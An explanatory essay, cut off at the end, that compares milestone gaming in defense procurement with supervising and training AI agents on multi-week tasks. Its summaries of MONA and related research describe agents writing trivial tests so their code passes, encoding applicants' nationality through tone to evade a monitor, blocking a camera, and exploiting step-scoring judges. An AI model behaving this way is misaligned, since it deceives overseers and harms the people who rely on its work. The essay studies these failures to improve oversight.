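# Milestone gaming in defense and infrastructure programs, and how to supervise AI agents on multi-week work

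## How intermediate progress is measured in procurement and in agent work

Milestone gaming means raising a score for intermediate progress without bringing the finished product closer. It can arise wherever someone rewards unfinished work, and defense and infrastructure programs are the familiar setting. A warship or a power station takes years to build. Few suppliers can carry the whole cost until delivery, and a buyer who waited until then to judge the work would discover problems after spending the money. Buyers therefore attach credit or payment to things they can check along the way, such as a design review, an engine test or a length of cable laid. Some suppliers have earned that credit or payment with work that did not advance the ship or the plant.

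AI agents now raise the same problem. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to choose and carry out one action after another toward a goal. Someone who gives an agent a month of work has to decide, long before the result exists, whether to let it continue, correct it or stop it. A developer who trains agents has to decide which intermediate results to reward, if any. The options are to reward good intermediate work, reward only the finished result, or watch the intermediate work without rewarding it. Choosing among them requires a way to measure progress on unfinished work, and US defense buyers have had formal rules for that since the 1960s.

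### How long is a long task?

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, November 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It collects quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, then waits three weeks for the goods and deals with whatever happens in between. The agent is responsible for the purchase for weeks, but it spends most of that time waiting for people and other systems.

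*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. It distinguishes this from "autonomy time", the length of task an agent can complete at a fixed reliability, such as 50 percent, measured in the hours a human would need. A "four-week task" can therefore mean four weeks on the calendar, or a few days of machine work that would take a person four weeks. For supervision, the number of actions probably matters more than calendar time, because each action can go wrong unnoticed. Calendar time mostly determines how often a human could check the work.

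According to Chen and colleagues, agents on long tasks typically fail by losing track of an earlier decision, drifting from the goal, or declaring a half-finished job done. The last of these is the simplest form of false milestone, and a good reason for an overseer to want firmer evidence than the agent's own report.

### Earned value

Spending is the easiest thing to measure on an unfinished project, but it is a poor guide to progress. *What EVM Is*, published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, illustrates this with an example of earned value management (EVM). A contract calls for four miles of railway track in four weeks for $4 million. After three weeks, the crew has laid only one mile, though the contractor seems to be saving money because it has spent only $2 million. At that rate, the full four miles will cost $8 million and take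 twelve weeks.

Earned value, the missing figure, is the budgeted cost of the work credited as done so far, whatever that work actually cost. Here it is $1 million, the budget for one mile. Managers compare it with planned value and actual cost. Planned value is the budgeted cost of the work due by now under the baseline, the time-phased budget and plan for the whole project. Actual cost is what the contractor has spent on the work.

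Take a project with a total budget of $100 million. At mid-project the baseline calls for $50 million of work, the contractor has credit for $45 million, and it has spent $60 million. Someone who looked only at spending against plan would see an excess of $10 million. The true cost overrun so far is $15 million, because the $60 million bought only $45 million of budgeted work. Two ratios express the position:

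- Cost performance index (CPI) = earned value / actual cost = 45 / 60 = 0.75. Each dollar spent has produced 75 cents of budgeted work.
- Schedule performance index (SPI) = earned value / planned value = 45 / 50 = 0.90. The contractor has done 90 percent of the work due by this date.

To forecast the final cost, analysts add the money already spent to the cost of the remaining work, adjusted for efficiency. GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* gives the general formula, with a choice of efficiency index:

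final cost = actual cost + (total budget − earned value) / efficiency index

With CPI as the index, the forecast is 60 + (100 − 45) / 0.75, or about $133 million. Because earned value divided by CPI equals actual cost, the actual-cost terms cancel, leaving total budget divided by CPI, or 100 / 0.75. An analyst who expects the delay to add cost can instead divide the remaining budgeted work by CPI multiplied by SPI, here 0.675, which gives a forecast of about $141 million.

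We can use the same numbers to check a contractor's promise to recover. To finish on the original budget, this contractor would have to do the remaining $55 million of work with the remaining $40 million. That is $1.38 of work for every dollar spent, and so far it has managed 75 cents. GAO's rule of thumb is that an estimate is too optimistic if the required efficiency exceeds the achieved efficiency by more than five percentage points.

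The evidence that past efficiency predicts future efficiency comes from completed contracts. Christensen (1999), in *Value Cost Management Report to Evaluate the Contractor's Estimate at Completion*, cites research on defense contracts in which the cumulative CPI moved by no more than 10 percent from its value at the 20 percent completion point, and mostly got worse. He therefore treats the CPI forecast as a reasonable floor for the final cost. On that view, $133 million is close to the lowest final cost to expect. A weakness of the schedule index is that it drifts back to 1.0 as a project ends, however late, because by then the contractor has done all the planned work.

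All of these calculations depend on the $45 million in earned value. Actual cost comes from an accounting system and planned value from a baseline the parties agreed on earlier, but to determine earned value, someone has to decide each month how much of an unfinished job counts as done.

### Rules for crediting unfinished work

Planners divide a project into work packages, which are small tasks with their own budgets. Christensen notes that a large project may have more than 100,000 of them. A finished package earns its full budget and an unstarted one earns nothing, but it is hard to determine how much a partly finished package has earned.

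Suppose a $10 million package consists of designing, building and testing a pump, and the team has designed and built it but not tested it. The table lists the usual crediting rules, as GAO describes them, and the credit the team would get under each. The milestone weights (20 percent for design, 50 for building, 30 for testing) and the manager's estimate of 80 percent are invented for this example.

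| Rule | How it works | Where it fits | Credit for the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/100 | Nothing until the package is complete | Packages that start and end within one reporting period | $0 |
| 50/50 | Half at the start, half at completion | Small packages spanning at most two periods | $5 million |
| Weighted milestones | A set share for each observable milestone | Longer packages with tangible intermediate results | $7 million |
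| Percent complete | An estimate of the share of work done | Work with objective, quantifiable completion | $8 million |

Depending on the rule, the same untested pump earns credit for anything from nothing to $8 million. The first two rules leave little room for judgment, but only if planners divide the work into very small pieces, and a pump is too long a job for them. For work such as laying cable or pouring concrete, a team can count the units completed. For activities without a product, such as program management, it can credit "level of effort", meaning that value accrues as time passes. GAO advises scrutiny when more than about 15 percent of a budget is credited this way, because such credit does not measure progress.

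The contractor's own staff mostly choose and apply these rules. GAO says the managers or teams responsible for each block of work should choose the rule before work starts. The buyer's staff meet the contractor before or soon after the award to check whether the baseline is realistic, and on larger contracts the government also inspects the measuring system. The Department of Defense (DoD) *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 34*, in force since February 2026, requires contractors with cost-reimbursement or incentive contracts of $50 million or more to follow a standard with 32 guidelines. From $100 million, they also need a government finding that their system complies. DoD discourages earned value on firm-fixed-price contracts, where the contractor pays for any overrun. It exempts contracts that are primarily for software, which is a large part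 of what agents produce.

These methods have rough equivalents in agent work. An agent that ticks off items on its own to-do list is using the percent-complete method, with itself as the only judge. Requiring a test suite to pass before a task counts at all is close to the 0/100 method.

### Paying before delivery

Earned value measures progress, and a buyer can collect it without basing payments on it. Payments made before delivery follow separate rules and are known in US contracting as contract financing. On fixed-price defense contracts, this financing usually takes one of two forms.

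Progress payments based on cost reimburse a share of what the contractor has spent. The rates in DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 32* are 80 percent for large firms and 90 percent for small ones. Because these payments depend on spending, a contractor can qualify for them in a month when the product has hardly advanced. DoD allows progress payments based on the percentage or stage of completion only for construction and for building, converting or repairing ships.

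Under performance-based payments, the government and the contractor agree on a list of events, such as the delivery of a major component or a successful test, and the government pays a set amount as the contractor completes each one. *Subpart 32.10* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) requires every event to be an integral and necessary part of the work, and the contract must describe what counts as success. Signing a contract or letting time pass does not qualify. An event need not be critical, but the government must be able to verify it readily. Some events are cumulative, which means the contractor must complete certain earlier events before it is paid. These payments may not total more than 90 percent of the price.

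Federal rules make performance-based payments the preferred method, but DoD uses them less than progress payments. GAO's *Contract Financing* (2024) reports about $28 billion in progress payments and about $22 billion in performance-based payments in fiscal 2023. Negotiating the events and their values can take months, according to DoD officials, and the method works best for stable production lines, where both sides know from experience what the events are and what they cost.

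Neither form of financing adds to the price. The government recovers the money by deducting it from what it owes on delivery. *FAR Overhaul*, the revised rulebook that DoD now uses, calls this liquidation. Suppose a large firm builds one item at a cost of $9 million for a price of $10 million. With progress payments, it receives up to $7.2 million during the work and the remaining $2.8 million when the government accepts the item. With performance-based payments, it can receive up to $9 million before acceptance and the remaining $1 million on acceptance. If the firm defaults, the government is entitled to recover the financing.

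A milestone payment of this kind is closer to an interest-free loan than to a bonus, and the regulation forbids using the events to reward performance beyond what the contract requires. An early milestone gets the contractor its money sooner, which can be worth a good deal. GAO reported in 2019 that a company's internal rate of return can be significantly higher on contracts with government financing than on those it funds itself. An agent in training has a different incentive, because points for a milestone normally stay in the total even if the final product fails, unless the designer arranges to take them back.

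### Methods, parts and finished products

Supervisors of unfinished work can approve a method, check an intermediate product or check the final product. Discussions of "process" and "outcome" often fail to distinguish these three.

In procurement, approving a contractor's method, checking an intermediate product, and checking the final product are separate acts. When the government rules on whether a contractor's earned value system meets the standard, it is judging the method, and the ruling does not depend on the progress of any particular ship. When a contracting officer confirms that an engine passed its test and releases a payment, the officer is checking an intermediate product. Acceptance at delivery is the check on the final product.

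For agents, the corresponding terms are process-based supervision, milestone reward and outcome-based supervision. Suppose an agent has four weeks to move a company's billing records to a new database. Under process-based supervision, the overseer reads the agent's plan to move the records in batches and reconcile the totals after each batch, and approves the plan if it seems sound, without waiting for results. With a milestone reward, the agent earns points when a script confirms at the end of the first week that 100,000 records are in the new database. Outcome-based supervision rewards the agent only if customers receive correct bills at the end.

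The milestone in this example is a small outcome, so it has more in common with the final check than with the approval of the plan. The script only counts records, so an agent that copied them with the amounts scrambled would still earn the points. Rewarding the agent at the end of each week instead of the end of the month gives more frequent information and shortens the time an error can go unnoticed, but the agent is still rewarded for anything that passes the check. Under process-based supervision, the agent earns credit for steps that an overseer finds sound. The overseer can mistake a wrong step for a sound one, and this weakness in judgment calls for different remedies.

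How often work is judged is separate from what it is judged on, though the research vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. Chen and colleagues find that a single reward or pass/fail check at the end becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and that researchers respond by producing denser signals for individual steps, including from process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Some of these models learn from people's verdicts on whether a step is correct. Others learn from how often a step leads to a right final answer, so their step scores reflect outcomes.

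A process check can also become a milestone that a contractor is paid to reach. A project baseline review, for example, is meant to examine the project's plan. GAO advises against tying a contractor's fee to the date of such a review, because the contractor may then hold the review before the plan is ready.

### Rewards in training, checks in deployment

For agents, the timing of the judgment also matters. During training, a developer scores an agent's attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make behavior like the high-scoring attempts more likely. If a flawed milestone awards points for scrambled records over thousands of attempts, the model may learn to produce the required number of records even if they are scrambled, and it can carry that tendency into other tasks.

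A check on a deployed agent does not change the model. People use the result to decide whether to let the work continue, send it back, restrict the agent's access or stop paying for the run. The same flawed record count would now cause one bad migration at one company. The agent may still adapt within the task, because a model that has read the acceptance script, or received three rejections from it, can write its next attempt to satisfy the script. The check also becomes a reward if the developer uses its results in later training.

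Chen and colleagues warn that developers may train agents on step-level signals and then evaluate them with measures that share the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An error in those assumptions would raise both the training score and the evaluation score, so comparing them would not reveal it.

A contractor is in both situations at once. It faces checks on the current contract, and on the next one its managers will remember which claims the buyer accepted.

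### What counts as gaming

Gaming means raising a measured score without advancing the purpose the measure stands for. Unlike fraud, it does not require intent to deceive. A contractor may game a measure while keeping to the letter of the contract, and an agent may do so because training favored the behavior, even if no one could confidently say it had a plan. Gaming differs from an ordinary mistake in that the contractor or agent does something because it counts toward the score, or did in the past.

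An honest error can make a contractor's cost performance index (CPI) look better than it should for a while. This happens when the contractor credits completed work before its accounting system has recorded the bills. GAO lists this among the reasons to investigate favorable figures as well as bad ones. Over time, such errors should raise CPI in some cases and lower it in others, and they should disappear when someone corrects the books.

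Errors do tend toward optimism, but usually in the forecast rather than in the measurement of completed work. Christensen gives the example of the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft. In April 1990 the contractors had credit for $1,491 million of work and had spent $1,950 million, a CPI of 0.76. The formulas projected a final cost between $5.3 billion and $6.6 billion, while the contractors estimated $4.4 billion. The problem was visible in the data, and a Navy cost analyst had briefed higher figures to the program office, but the Navy's program manager chose a lower one and reported it upward as the most likely. The Navy's inquiry found the program's goals too optimistic and indicated that the program office may have suppressed adverse information. The buyer's side shared in this conduct, which did not depend on false credit for work.

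Progress measures can also mislead without any manipulation by the contractor if the buyer chooses the wrong ones. NASA tracked contractors' earned value on its Space Launch System rocket against an internal launch target of December 2017, although its formal commitment was November 2018. GAO found that the data gave little insight into progress toward the committed date. Similarly, a supplier who collects payment for completing an unimportant event on an agreed payment list has done what the buyer asked.

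Front-loading means placing more budget or payment on early events than the work in them is worth. It makes a project's early results look better and leaves too little money for later work. A contractor might do it to hide trouble or to get cash sooner, but GAO also reports DoD's experience that all contracts are front-loaded to some degree, because planners know more about near-term work than about distant work. To call a particular case gaming, an auditor therefore needs evidence beyond the shape of the budget, such as a baseline that moved each time costs rose.

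Whether an agent has gamed a measure or only exposed a poor one often depends on what it was told. Tests for a piece of software might cover only half the requirements, and an agent might build only that half. If the agent never saw the other requirements, it has exposed a poor measure. If its instructions listed every requirement and it dropped the untested ones because no test would catch the omission, it has gamed the tests. The two programs could be identical, and an overseer who sees only the test results cannot tell which happened.

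## The case for rewarding intermediate work

Supporters of rewarding intermediate work make two main arguments, one about learning and one about safety. The learning argument is that a single reward at the end of a long run contains too little information about which decisions were good. It supports both milestone rewards and process-based supervision. The safety argument is that an agent credited only for steps a person understands has no incentive to find methods nobody foresaw. It supports only process-based supervision, and only if the training method stops later rewards from influencing earlier steps.

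### One reward for a thousand decisions

In a common form of reinforcement learning (RL), the agent attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average. It then makes every action in an above-average attempt more likely and every action in a below-average attempt less likely. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, notes that a wrong tool call at turn 3 of a below-average attempt therefore gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Working out which decisions caused a result is called "credit assignment". Agent runs typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns, and in one software-repair setup they averaged about 64.

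To see how the signal weakens, suppose an agent gets each decision right 99 percent of the time, and a single wrong decision ruins the run.

| Decisions in the run | Runs that succeed | Rise in the chance of success from getting one given decision right | Correct decisions in an average failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91 percentage points | 9 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 percentage points | 98 |
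| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.004 percentage points | 990 |

Getting one decision right makes an obvious difference to the result of a run with 10 decisions, but almost none in a run with 1,000, because some other decision will nearly always spoil the longer run. If each decision is right 99% of the time, about one 1,000-decision run in 23,000 succeeds, and each failure penalizes about 990 correct decisions along with 10 wrong ones.

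Real agents can recover from mistakes, and their errors are not independent. Chen and colleagues treat independent errors as a useful starting model rather than an established law, and describe long runs that either go well or fail badly. Even so, success can be very rare early in training. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small language model attempt several kinds of long task, and 96.5 percent of the attempts failed. In 85.6 percent of the groups of attempts, none succeeded, so the algorithm could learn nothing from comparing final results. Yet human annotators and a language model acting as judge found useful information, such as a valid operation or measurable progress, in 72.2 percent of the actions in failed attempts.

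According to a derivation in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), labeling every step reduces the number of training examples needed by a factor that grows roughly as n/ln n, where n is the number of steps. The formula gives a factor of about 6.7 at 20 steps, 21.7 at 100, and 145 at 1,000.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", if the training data cover the relevant situations well enough. The theorem rules out a gap that grows exponentially with length, but it is compatible with the earlier result, because n/ln n grows more slowly than n. A factor of 145 is still possible, and it would matter a great deal to anyone paying for four-week runs.

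Step scores can also be wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaStep* that algorithms often estimate a step's worth from what happened afterward, so later actions and luck distort the estimate. Their method gives a step's score less weight when later chance events explain most of the variation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the mix of whole-run and step-level credit for each decision, and achieved the highest average success rates among the methods it compared on simulated household and shopping tasks. Both methods keep the final reward and use step credit to refine it.

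The cleanest way to find out whether a step helped is to go back to the moment before it, try something else and compare the results. This is often impossible on real work, where an agent cannot unsend an email, for example. Human labels are expensive. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that step-level evaluation is hardest to build for the agents that most need it. Reading the log afterward may not show whether a step helped either. Zhang constructs two situations in which the same action helps in one and hurts in the other, but the logs are identical because they omit the fact that distinguishes the two.

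### What the mathematics experiments found

The first direct comparisons of process and outcome supervision for language models used math problems, where people can check both the answer and the steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on grade-school problems using a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained the outcome-based version on the model's own solutions that had reached the right answer, and the process-based version to imitate complete human solutions.

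The two versions got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5 percent and 22.3 percent. The outcome-based version needed only a few tokens of human-supplied answer per question, while the process-based version needed hundreds for the full solutions. But among solutions with correct answers, 19.8 percent from the outcome-based version contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4 percent from the process-based one. One such solution stated that there are "2 days in a day" but still correctly concluded that a man uses 12 face masks in two days.

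With better methods for choosing among candidate solutions, the best figures were 12.4 percent for training directly on final answers and 3.8 percent for the process-based approach trained with RL. The ratings are noisy. The 12.4 percent is an average across raters, and it falls to 2.1 percent when both raters must find an error and rises to 22.8 percent when only one must.

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score solutions. One trained only on final answers agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77 percent. It had apparently learned to check steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation: if the steps largely determine the result, a model that predicts the result well must keep track of the steps. The effect weakens when the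 result depends less on the steps. That is probably the case in a month of software work, where a careless design decision may never show up in the acceptance test, whereas a wrong step in mathematics usually spoils the answer.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A reward model trained on these labels then selected one of many candidate solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2 percent of its selections were correct. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, 72.9 percent were correct, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on outcomes.

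Those two reward models had learned from different data, so the team also ran a controlled comparison, training small reward models on identical solutions and using the large reward model in place of human labelers. Step supervision performed better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to simpler credit assignment, since each label shows where a solution first went wrong. They called the result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, and said nobody knew how broadly it would apply outside mathematics.

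This result is weaker evidence about training agents than it may appear, because the team never trained the model that wrote the solutions against the step scores. That model was therefore never rewarded for steps that scored well without being correct. The human labels were also very expensive. According to Chen and colleagues, most later work has looked for ways to score steps without them, because no one can afford 800,000 judgments for each kind of agent task.

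### Approving steps instead of results

The safety argument predates most of these experiments. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) explained why their organization, Ought, was building its AI research assistant from steps that people could understand and check. They began with tasks where nobody can wait for the outcome, such as forecasting decades ahead or setting policy. People already trust much work before seeing its outcome. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan well, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

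Their second concern was gaming. Any measure of an outcome is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a sufficiently capable system may find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the work. For example, developers could train an AI that advises a company on product launches by rewarding it for later returns, which favors whatever looks good in hindsight. They could instead reward choices that a supervisor, helped by other AI tools, judges to be good beforehand. The AI would then gain nothing by manipulating the returns, because they would not affect its training.

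This approach requires someone to break a long task into short pieces that make sense on their own. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that training a whole system on one final metric almost always produces a better score on that metric than this approach does. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained on a final metric had already displaced more structured ones. In response to the Ought essay, a reader on the forum LessWrong objected that people have limited time for supervision and might do better to spend it specifying the outcome more carefully.

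### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the safety argument into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The difference from ordinary RL lies in what each action is trained to maximize:

- Ordinary RL: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps
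- MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

Approval is the overseer's advance estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It replaces later rewards as the source of foresight, and it must not depend on the action's actual results.

The agent from the previous section moves billing records to a new database. In the first week, it writes the check that will later compare old and new totals. Under ordinary RL, a lax check can increase the agent's reward for the rest of the month because every later batch passes it, so training reinforces writing it that way. Under MONA, the agent's credit for the first week depends only on how good the check looks to the overseer. Later passes don't add to that credit, so the agent has no incentive to make the check lax.

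Rewarding steps doesn't provide this protection if the algorithm still adds up rewards over the whole run, because the agent then learns steps that look good and also set up high rewards later. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by giving both kinds of agent the same step rewards in three test environments.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model graded whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on held-out tests.

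The second environment involved simulated loan applications. The agent first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The agent trained with ordinary RL almost never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more favorably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, its decisions changed. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

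The third was a simple grid world in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera with one box and score with both. The MONA agent pushed in only one box, as intended.

This protection is easily lost. In another experiment on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with the result a fixed copy of the model got when it finished the job. The agent again learned to hint at nationality through tone, and the fixed copy picked up the hints. This happened because approval now depended on consequences, which the agent could influence.

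MONA gives up some performance by design. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. A MONA agent can still outperform its overseer. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from each resulting position, the trained agent will, in theory, do at least as well as the expert. But it cannot learn long plans whose value the expert fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss of performance was too great for the systems of early 2025 and recommended monitoring those systems more closely instead.

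The method does not address cheating within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that returns the expected answer to each test. Steps therefore have to be small enough for the overseer to judge well, and the agent still has an incentive to make each one look better than it is. The language-model experiments had only two steps each, and the longer experiment took place in a toy world, so they are weak evidence about agents that take hundreds of actions with real tools.

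### Early warning and cash for suppliers

Buyers of ships and aircraft reward intermediate work for more practical reasons, one of which is early warning. If a contractor's cost efficiency changes little after the first fifth of the work, as Christensen's evidence suggests, a buyer can learn of a likely overrun while most of the work remains. Tying payments to events also gives the contractor a reason to produce evidence of progress on time.

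The other is cash for suppliers who cannot carry years of costs alone. The buyer can also benefit because, according to GAO, DoD's pricing guidelines suggest a profit rate one to two percentage points lower when the government provides financing, or roughly $100,000 to $200,000 less on a contract with $10 million in costs. Performance-based payments also help firms new to defense work, because they do not require the approved accounting system that cost-based progress payments do.

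Only part of this case applies to agents. An agent has no payroll to meet between milestones, although a company that sells an agent's work may need money for computing. Early warning is as useful with an agent as with a shipyard, but a supervisor can get it by inspecting the milestone without rewarding it.

### Steps that look sound and lead nowhere

The main objection is that an overseer can approve one sensible step after another without the job getting done. The billing agent might survey the old database, write a migration plan, revise it after comments and add a reporting tool. Each step seems to deserve approval, but after two weeks the agent has not moved any records.

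Lightman and colleagues saw something similar while collecting their data. At first, labelers built solutions one step at a time from a model's suggestions. The solutions often got stuck in long series of reasonable steps that made "frustratingly slow progress", so the team switched to labeling complete solutions. Automated judges can have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues report that step-scoring models tend to reward plausible-looking steps over correct ones unless something outside the model anchors their scores.

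Supporters can reply that the overseer should judge usefulness as well as soundness. Lightman's labelers were instructed to rate a correct step as positive only if it also moved toward the solution. MONA's approval likewise estimates how much a step helps, so a third revision of the migration plan should earn very little. This depends on how well the overseer can predict what will help. In the grid world, agents with less accurate approval had to look further ahead to perform well, which also made cheating more likely. But when they looked a moderate distance ahead, they still did the task well without blocking the camera.

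Supporters of rewarding intermediate work can also argue that a stalled project is better than a hidden failure. If an agent building a billing system stalls, its owner will notice because there is nothing to deliver. An agent that has learned to fool the final check delivers a system that appears to work, and customers may get wrong bills for months. This argument is convincing when hidden failures do serious damage, but weak when a good final test exists. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend, as a rule of thumb, using outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success is available and process feedback otherwise.

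An overseer could also review finished projects and stop approving the kinds of steps that produced nothing useful. That would make approval more accurate, but outcomes would again influence approval, though more slowly and indirectly than in the loan experiment. The MONA experiments did not test how much of this feedback an overseer can use before agents start to exploit it.

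## The case for rewarding only the finished result, and what it costs

Supporters of outcome-based supervision would pay only for the finished product, because any measure of unfinished work is a proxy that a supplier or an agent can game. For example, a buyer who pays only for a working billing system never has to decide whether the third revision of a migration plan was useful.

They add that the people doing the work usually know more about methods than the buyer does. A buyer who rewards particular steps can pay for a worse method or rule out a better one that the buyer hasn't thought of. All of this assumes the buyer can recognize a good result on delivery, which is much easier for some products than for others.

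### Fixed prices, outcomes and working software

In procurement, the most familiar way to reward only the finished result is the firm-fixed-price contract, although DoD often finances much of the work before delivery. The supplier bears any overrun, so it has a reason to meet the specification cheaply, but this helps little if the specification is wrong.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Outcome-Based Contracting Reorients Government IT Acquisition Around Public Value and Mission Results* recommends tying contracts to what a service achieves for its users. A call-center contract might set a goal of resolving callers' problems 30 percent faster and let the contractor propose the technology. Funding and renewal would depend on measured results, under whatever pricing model the agency chose.

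The main case study is a telephone system that the Social Security Administration ordered from Verizon in 2020. The contract set detailed technical requirements and measured progress by milestones. The system went live in December 2023, and the agency abandoned it in August 2024, at a total cost of more than $160 million. It had six separate queues, and staff on one could not take calls from another. The agency still paid Verizon the rest of the $125 million contract when it stopped the work.

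The Federation of American Scientists blames several causes, including outdated requirements and a ten-year planning horizon, so the case does not isolate the effect of paying for milestones. It also shows that outcome measures can mislead. Average speed of answer measures a result, but it is still a proxy for what callers want. The way the agency counted callbacks reduced the reported waiting time without necessarily getting callers help any sooner.

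18F, a former digital services team in the US government, took a stricter line on software. Its guide covers agile projects, in which a team builds software in short cycles and revises its plans as it learns. In *Doing the work*, Rivera, Myers and colleagues write that the only meaningful measure of such a project is working software that is valuable to its users. If research with users reveals that a planned feature is hardly worth having, a team that must deliver it by a certain date still has a reason to build it. They also warn that compliance reports are likely to describe a project as going well whatever its real state.

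In practice, 18F did not make pay depend on results. Under the contracts that Rivera and colleagues recommend, the government pays for hours worked, up to a ceiling. A technical lead spends four to eight hours per team reviewing the code after each sprint and sends back anything below standard. If a team has delivered nothing of value to users after six months, the agency meets with the team to decide whether to continue.

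Asking for a small finished result every sprint avoids a long wait for the final one. In the first week, the billing agent could move one small group of customers to the new database and send them correct bills. Those bills would be useful even if the project stopped there, unlike a count of copied records.

### Training on answers that a program can check

A well-known AI example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reward gave equal weight to getting the final answer right and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. A program checked the final answer by comparing a math answer with the known one or by running code against tests. Neither part of the reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

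DeepSeek trained the model with the group comparison described earlier, using 16 attempts at each question. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It also began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although nobody had rewarded either habit directly. DeepSeek's researchers had suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. Their training left room for surprising moves like AlphaGo's, which MONA gives up for the sake of safety.

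The team also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for not using them. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Checking whether a step is correct is also hard, because automated labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Finally, a model in training will inevitably learn to exploit a judge that is itself a trained model, and retraining the judge takes computing power and complicates the process.

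The last reason applies to learned judges of final answers as well as learned judges of steps, and DeepSeek avoided both for reasoning tasks. That reason therefore supports fixed rules over learned judges. It favors rewarding final answers only because a rule can often determine whether an answer is right but rarely whether a step is sound. The researchers also cautioned that their failure with process reward models did not prove the models unworkable, and they found them good at ranking finished answers.

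Later work has weakened the objection about labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to train a step judge without step labels or known final answers, and the resulting judge is competitive with those trained on expert labels.

The objection about exploitation has held up better. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) found that the process score kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. Using several judges trained on different parts of the data did not help, because all their scores rose together. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a model trained only on process rewards fell to 2.4 percent on a set of olympiad problems. When stuck, the model drifted into memorized material that scored well, then confidently answered a different problem.

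*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to reply "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and remedies this by adding rewards for verifiably correct final answers. Some of the failures came from how the algorithm compared scores, so a better algorithm might avoid them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome rewards as the hardest to exploit, but attributes this to their reliance on known correct answers. A learned judge of finished essays would have no such answers to rely on. DeepSeek used learned judges for general tasks such as writing only in the last 400 of one stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked gaming.

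Outcome rewards also don't control qualities that the check doesn't measure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, but this didn't reduce its reward as long as the answer was right. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted slightly worse performance.

Training on final answers also requires a model that already succeeds some of the time. If each attempt has a 15.6 percent chance of success, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 93 percent of the time. In the earlier example of a 1,000-decision run, fewer than one group in 1,000 would contain a success. A method that works for competition problems may therefore fail on month-long projects unless the agent is already good at them.

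### Long proofs and a reliable final check

Some of the most impressive long agent projects are in formal mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. In August 2026, agents running an internal Anthropic model used the programming language Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* notes that people had expected the job to take years.

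*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a rerun with a newer model and far more agents. The agents started with some help from the first project, including 47 lemmas (small supporting theorems) already proved there. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) covers an even larger job, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

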